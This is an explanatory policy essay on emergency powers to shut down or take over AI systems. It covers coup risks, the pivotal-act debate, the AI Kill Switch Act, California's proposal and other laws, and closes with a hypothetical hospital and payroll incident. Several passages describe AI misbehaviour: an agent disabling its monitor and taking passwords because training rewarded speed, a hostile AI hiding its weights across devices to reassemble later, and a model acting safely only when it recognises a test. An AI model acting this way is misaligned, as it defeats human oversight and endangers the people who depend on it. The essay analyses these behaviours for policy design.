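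The premise about control looks weakest on the evidence of 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted outside the limits their developers had set. A plotter could not be sure that his AI would hand him power. This may deter a cautious plotter, but an attempt would still be dangerous. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter pointed out that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it under control. A failed human coup could then become a takeover by the AI.

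Competition is a better reason for doubt. While several developers have similar models, a plotter using one model faces opponents using the others. An emergency takeover could remove this protection, particularly if a government merged the leading developers or stopped all but one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore advise governments to avoid a single centralized AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. They want developers to prohibit their models from helping with coups, search the models for hidden loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with a range of outside bodies. However, each additional body with access to a dangerous model increases the chance that someone will misuse it.

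Teaching a model to refuse is also difficult. Yoon claimed that his martial law was legal, so a model would have had to decide within minutes a question that took the Constitutional Court months. A model that refused too readily could obstruct a legitimate response to an attack, which is the Pentagon's complaint about restrictions on Claude. But a rule against helping to disarm a legislature or shut down a court would cover the clearest cases without requiring fine legal judgment.

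### The dispute over a "pivotal act"

Some AI safety researchers have discussed taking emergency control of AI development everywhere at once. A "pivotal act" is a single step by one group, drastic enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. In practice, that means preventing everyone else from building an AI that could destroy the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, made the case for taking emergency control in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expects that soon after one developer learns to build such an AI, others will too. Even if the first is careful, a careless competitor could kill everyone some months later. He argues that neither persuasion nor any AI weak enough to be safe would stop them all in time. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes his conclusion: "There are no pivotal weak acts." Yudkowsky therefore thinks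 the careful developer would have to use a powerful AI for one forceful task. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI models. He meant it to show how much power the task would take, not as a plan.

Critch, also an AI safety researcher, had set out his objection earlier that year in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thinks even planning such an act does harm. If competitors learned that a laboratory intended to destroy their chips, they would fear that it might wreck the world by mistake and would rush to build powerful AI first. The laboratory would also need staff willing to attack other companies' property and ignore national borders. Its chief executive could not fully trust them, because one might decide that the greater good required stealing the AI and using it against the laboratory.

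Critch accepts that humanity may need a change as large as the one Yudkowsky wants, but he would rather have many states and companies bring it about in stages. His example is a worldwide network that detects rogue AI and uses electromagnetic pulses to disable the computers running it. One country might design the equipment while others installed it on their own territory. Nobody would see a single group preparing to change the whole world. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and might fail.

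In a reply that another commenter attributes to Yudkowsky, the writer asked who would run the pulse emitters and watch every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had deliberately chosen a frightening example because vague plans sound safer than they are. Others pointed out that a false alarm could lead to an attack on another country's equipment. They also debated whether a rogue AI could hack the detectors, which would need complicated software and frequent updates.

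This exchange barely covers the period after the act. Burning every chip would stop development only until factories had made more, so whoever did it would have to control the factories or keep burning chips. Yudkowsky's argument is about surviving the first months or years, and doesn't address who should hold that power later or when they should give it up. Critch's network would also have to operate indefinitely. It would spread the power out, since each country could switch off its own part, but a country that did so could then shelter a dangerous project.

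The emergencies in Canada and South Korea ended quickly when someone outside the executive could end them or refuse to extend them. This supports Critch's worry about one group holding the power, since there might be no outsider strong enough to do that after a successful pivotal act. Yudkowsky can answer that an unaccountable group is still better than extinction. That is a strong answer if his forecast is right, but every competing group that believed the forecast would have the same reason to act first.

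### When limits make an authority too slow

Strict limits on emergency powers also harm some people. David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele use the term "executive underreach" for leaders who do too little in a crisis, citing the presidents of Brazil and the United States during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that a government can often protect people effectively without declaring an emergency. This is true for AI when a developer cooperates or an ordinary regulator can order a shutdown, but much less so if nobody has the authority to act before a system spreads.

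Requiring a legislature's approval need not take long, since South Korea's legislature voted within about three hours, but an AI attack could be over by then. Granting emergency powers for a short initial period without a vote, and requiring a vote for a longer period, would avoid most of the delay.

A fixed deadline can also end containment too early. Suppose that investigators need 60 days on average to find and remove the cause of an AI incident, and are equally likely to finish on any day (the figures are invented). The chance that they are still working after t days is

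exp(−t/60).

About 61% of incidents are still unresolved after 30 days, and about 22% after 90 days. Under a 30-day limit without renewal, the authority would therefore have to release the system too soon in most cases. Under a 90-day limit, this would happen in about one case in five, but the authority would keep its special powers for weeks after many of the other incidents were over.

Part of this conflict disappears if the authority's power and the system's shutdown have separate end dates. An official's control of a developer could end after 30 days while a court order or an ordinary safety rule kept the dangerous model switched off. The developer's management, staff and other services would return to normal, and investigators could take as long as they needed.

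Ending an emergency too late is harder to correct than ending it too soon. A legislature that ends one too soon can usually authorize another, provided the AI has not escaped in the meantime. But if it lets an official control a very capable AI for too long, the official may gain the means to ignore its next vote.

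## What should be settled before a shutdown or takeover is ordered?

Legislators need to set limits on emergency power before an emergency, because afterwards the official who holds the power has a reason to resist them. Practical arrangements also need to be made in advance, since a hospital cannot test a replacement model in the first hour of a shutdown, and a developer cannot work towards a restart condition that nobody has written. Existing plans and bills cover who may stop a model in much more detail than how it returns to service.

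### How far the response plans go

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their 2023 plan from cybersecurity. Under the plan, developers would decide in advance what will trigger a restriction, who may impose it and what customers will use in the meantime. They would also warn customers in their contracts that restrictions could be sudden, so that customers know to prepare. The last stage covers repairing the model, restoring service and reviewing what went wrong.

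In an imaginary case from the plan, a developer lets users send more requests per hour, which makes it practical to run agents unattended. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to be looking for trade secrets about computer chips. The developer's security team takes the matter to its head of information security and restores the old limit. It exempts customers approved beforehand, such as emergency services that use the model for narrow tasks, and contacts other safety-critical customers about alternatives. The team lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and improving its tracking.

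This plan has a named decision-maker, a fallback and a rough restart condition, but the developer makes every decision itself. The exemption also works only because the danger comes from other customers. If the model itself were misbehaving, it might misbehave at an emergency service too.

More recent plans deal with that possibility. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, one 2025 plan from RAND emphasizes how well organizations prepare and coordinate, and another concentrates on the institutions a response would need. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published the same year by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts incidents by severity and persistence, and recommends limiting where an AI system works, which tools it has and what it may do without permission. All three plans cover mostly preparation and containment, with relatively little on restoring service.

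Ross Gruetzemacher's own framework goes further. After an automatic shutdown, it would restart systems in a "safe mode", a restricted state for diagnosis, and keep them there until people had verified that the threat was gone. He worries that a hostile AI might prepare for its own return. In his example, it splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the authorities seem to be relaxing containment. This would take a huge number of stolen passwords, and the AI might run very slowly. But if it is possible at all, a few weeks without incident are not enough to justify a restart.

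Gruetzemacher also wants countries to protect supplies of food, medicine and electricity against the effects of a very large shutdown. Officials who expect the harm to be manageable are more likely to act when they need to. Preparation also makes intervention easier to justify under the test p × H × e > C, because it lowers C. An intervention is worthwhile once the chance that the threat is real exceeds C / (H × e). Suppose, with invented figures, that the threat would cause $10 billion in harm and a shutdown would avert half of it. A shutdown costing $1 billion then requires a chance above 20%, but if better preparation halves the cost, the threshold falls to 10%. At the lower threshold, officials would also order more shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary.

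In this framework, a fast recovery is inadequate if it concentrates power or closes off future choices. More severe measures need approval from more senior officials, but Gruetzemacher does not specify which officials. He also does not cover how to detect an incident or verify that it is real, so his safe mode still needs a test for when to end it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main U.S. proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. The July 13 text would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Regulators would update these definitions annually.

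Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The homeland security secretary could order any of these measures after an incident of one of four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
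- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The secretary could act before any damage occurs, since the last two kinds of incident don't require it. But the fourth kind is so broad that it could include an agent that misunderstands an instruction, which makes false alarms likely. The bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, so a trivial mistake would justify very little, although the secretary would make the first judgment about what was proportionate.

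The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which might cover the case lawmakers used to support it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they cited the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could answer that it ended when the agents left their controlled environment. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill, and should do so before a company has a reason to dispute it.

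The sponsors also pointed to the June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The bill would probably not have covered that case, because Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers asked. It also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls the same way again.

Authority would therefore remain divided. The bill names one decision-maker, the homeland security secretary, who would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. But it does not specify whose instructions take priority if the Pentagon needs a model for an operation on the day of an emergency order. A rule that gives the emergency order priority and defines how the Pentagon can request an exception would remove much of the confusion.

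A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company at the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay. The government must give notice and offer a hearing before it imposes a fine, which is too slow for an emergency, but it could ask a court to enforce the order.

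### What the bill leaves open after a shutdown

Once an order arrives, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection and report the incident to Congress. These are sensible rules for an investigation, especially the duty to preserve the weights, which would bar a company from deleting the best evidence of what went wrong.

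The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill would give hospitals and other customers no right of appeal.

There is no expiry date, regular review or restart condition, so a company that repaired its model might still need the secretary's consent to reopen, as Anthropic needed Lutnick's in June.

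The provisions for fallback services are also weak. Regulators would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, but they would not have to act on either. One supporter, quoted by Rep. Lieu's office, argued that developers who can monitor and stop their agents "will ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. Customers probably would trust a developer more if it could stop a faulty agent, but they might still hesitate to rely on a model that the government could remove indefinitely.

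The shutdown mechanism could help an attacker. Someone who forged an order, or broke into the system that carries it out, could cut off every hospital that used the model. Developers can already switch off the models they host, so the bill would not create this weakness, but the threat of heavy fines could push staff to obey a forged order. Developers could confirm each order through a separate channel and require two people to carry it out. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar rule for restarting power stations.

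He also wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect a system if anyone tampers with them. That is the right default against a dangerous AI, but an attacker could tamper with the breakers just to disrupt a hospital that relies on the system. The hospital's best protection is a fallback that does not depend on the model or the breakers.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, listed new cosponsors from both parties up to October 5 but no recorded votes. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

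### California's proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, he ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A state agency then worked with four outside experts to prepare recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set basic safety standards and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

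Under California's proposal, the developer would remain responsible for acting first. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could step in when a company refuses to contain its system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Their order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and cancel a shutdown order once the imminent danger passes. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

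The last condition needs more precise wording. A model that nobody can run poses no imminent danger, so the condition could seem to require lifting a successful shutdown within hours. A better rule would end the order once investigators had removed the cause of the danger, or once a less restrictive measure could keep people safe while the investigation continued.

Acting on an imminent threat lets the state prevent harm but makes false alarms more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real emergency begins on one day in 1,000, and that a monitor detects 95% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, it would detect 95 of the 100 emergencies and raise 999 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms would be real.

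If a second, equally accurate monitor had to agree, and the two made unrelated errors, about 90% of the joint alarms would be real, but the state would miss about 10% of emergencies instead of 5%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same false explanation from a model can mislead both monitors. One alarm might therefore justify blocking a few functions for a few hours, while a full shutdown would need independent confirmation.

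Companies would also have to prove that their shutdown procedures worked. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes regular tests by independent technical bodies to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. These tests should also include customers, because a developer can pass by switching off a model in ten minutes even if a hospital that relies on it cannot work without it the next morning.

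A tester's independence also depends on who hires them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The recommendations call for the state to license auditors and suggest that officials consider assigning them to companies. The same independence would be valuable in judging whether a stopped model is safe to restart.

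The recommendations acknowledge that the state could hardly disable a model already running on independent servers elsewhere. The federal bill has a similar gap. It could apply to a large cloud company that earns enough from hosting an open-weight model, but not to a small host or someone running a private copy. Supporters can fairly answer that most customers use the leading models through a few large companies, and that stopping those services quickly may prevent copies from spreading.

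A state order could also reach too far. If a developer could not separate users by location, an order from California might shut down a model worldwide, including for federal agencies. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the framework nationally. That would reduce the conflict between state and federal authority, but users abroad would still have no say.

The recommendations have no legal force. California's legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

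### Powers outside the United States

The European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. Before the Commission does so, its AI Office can open talks with the provider. If the provider offers measures to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the case.

This lets a provider resolve the problem without an indefinite ban, but the act sets no standard timetable for returning a withdrawn model. The procedure is better suited to a dispute lasting weeks than to an agent that is breaking into computers now. A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, though a challenge does not automatically suspend them.

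The British government has declined to create a dedicated kill switch for AI. Ministers do have very broad powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, though they did not use them even during the pandemic. When an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law may be inadequate, they can make temporary regulations, including ones that allow the government to take property. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The Act limits how long the regulations last, but it has no rules written for AI.

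China includes AI in its general emergency planning. The 2025 revision of its national emergency plan added AI security to the risks officials must prepare for. China's Emergency Response Law puts governments in charge of the response, requires them to end emergency measures once the danger is under control, and includes a stage for recovery. These rules cover every kind of disaster, so they do not specify which tests a model should pass before it runs again.

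| Plan or law | Who decides | What users fall back on | What permits a restart | When the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | The developer | Options agreed beforehand | Repair of the model | When the developer decides |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | More senior officials for severer measures | Protected supplies of food, medicine and power | Safe mode, then verification | Once people verify the threat is gone |
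| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Backups, if regulators require them | No test | No date |
| California's recommendations | State officials, subject to the courts | Whatever a narrower measure leaves running | Removal of the imminent danger | When that danger has passed |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No specific provision | Binding promises may resolve the case | No fixed date |
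| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, then Parliament | Whatever the regulations provide | No test for AI | 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations |

Of these laws and proposals, only the British act could readily be used to take over a developer. The others direct the company that already runs the model. A government that wanted to replace a developer's managers would first have to decide who would run the company, how to keep its engineers and when to return control, much as the FDIC does before it closes a bank.

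### From the first hour to the ninetieth day

A hypothetical case illustrates the missing rules. A hospital network uses a hosted model to draft discharge letters, sort patients' messages by urgency and update records. A software supplier uses agents based on the same model to write code and install it in the payroll systems of 3,000 small companies.

The case assumes a law that combines the federal bill's rules on evidence and appeals with California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure. The law also includes a restart condition, a right for customers to request exemptions, and end dates. An official's first order lasts three days. A judge can then approve extensions of up to 30 days each, but the official's emergency power ends on day 90.

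| Time | Decision | Hospitals | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Official suspends the model | Nurses sort messages and doctors write letters | Staff stop all automated changes |
| Day 3 | Judge approves a 30-day extension | Network requests an exemption | Engineers review recent code |
| Day 6 | Official allows an older model | Older model sorts routine messages | Older model suggests code to engineers |
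| Day 33 | Judge approves a limited return and a second extension | Repaired model drafts letters | Older model continues |
| Day 63 | Judge approves a wider return and a final extension | Repaired model sorts messages, with nurses checking | Agents work on a copy of the real systems |
| Day 90 | Emergency power ends | Normal service, with monitoring | Agents may install approved code |

The emergency begins when an agent at the software supplier switches off its monitor and copies passwords it does not need. The developer finds the same behaviour at two other customers. It blocks agents from using tools but refuses to suspend the model, because ordinary conversations look normal. The official named in the law confirms the evidence with a second monitor and orders the developer to suspend the model for everyone. A narrower order would be better if anyone could show that the block was working,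 but this model has already disabled one safeguard.

The supplier's agent program may still have instructions waiting after the suspension, so staff stop that too. They change every password the agents could reach and return the payroll systems to the last version that a person approved. They copy each machine's logs and files before cleaning it. The developer preserves the weights and its own records. The hospitals keep the instructions given to the model, its answers and its changes to patient records, but give investigators only the patient information the investigation requires. The federal bill would require only the developer to preserve evidence, although much of the evidence of what an agent did would be on computers belonging to the developer's customers.

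The hospitals receive 2,400 messages a day. A nurse can sort 30 an hour, and the network can spare six nurses for eight hours a day, enough for 1,440 messages. The backlog grows by 960 a day and reaches 4,800 by the end of day 5. From day 6 an older model sorts half of the new messages. The nurses sort the other 1,200 and have time for 240 old ones a day, so they clear the backlog in another 20 days.

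If the network had tested the older model beforehand and the official had approved it immediately, there would have been no backlog. Until the backlog is cleared, nurses need a quick way to find the urgent messages among the 4,800, because the total does not show how many patients are in danger. Doctors can check drug combinations with conventional software, which follows fixed rules and does not need the suspended model.

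The developer has 48 hours to ask the official to reconsider, and the official must answer by day 7. The developer can also argue before the judge on day 3 and has until day 60 to go to the appeals court. The hospitals ask to use the suspended model for letters only. The official refuses because the cause is still unknown and doctors can write the letters themselves, and must give the hospitals these reasons within a day. If no safe substitute existed and patients faced serious harm, the official could allow the narrowest essential use, with a person checking every answer.

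On day 18, investigators find that some training tasks rewarded agents for finishing quickly, and that agents finished faster without a monitor. The developer goes back to a version of the model saved before those tasks and retrains it without them. Testers assigned by the state replay the original incident, test the model in new situations and search for copies of the old model. The retrained model completes 600 tests without disabling a monitor.

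That result is less reassuring than it sounds. After n independent tests without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 / n,

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 600 tests, the limit is 0.5%. If the supplier ran 1,000 agent tasks a day, that rate would mean five failures a day. Showing that failures happen no more than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 clean tests, and even those could mislead if the model recognised that it was being tested.

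The return therefore depends on what the model can damage as well as how often it fails. Drafting letters comes first because a doctor reads each one and the model cannot change patient records. Message sorting follows once nurses have compared the model's choices with their own. The supplier's agents come back last because one bad change could reach 3,000 companies. At each stage, staff record failures and near misses, and after a serious one they move the model back to the previous stage.

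By day 90 the repaired model has passed each stage, and the official's power over the developer ends. If the model had failed, that power would still have ended, and a regulator would have had to ask a court for an ordinary safety order to keep the model switched off. The developer's managers would have been free to run the rest of the company, and the hospitals would already have had a working alternative.
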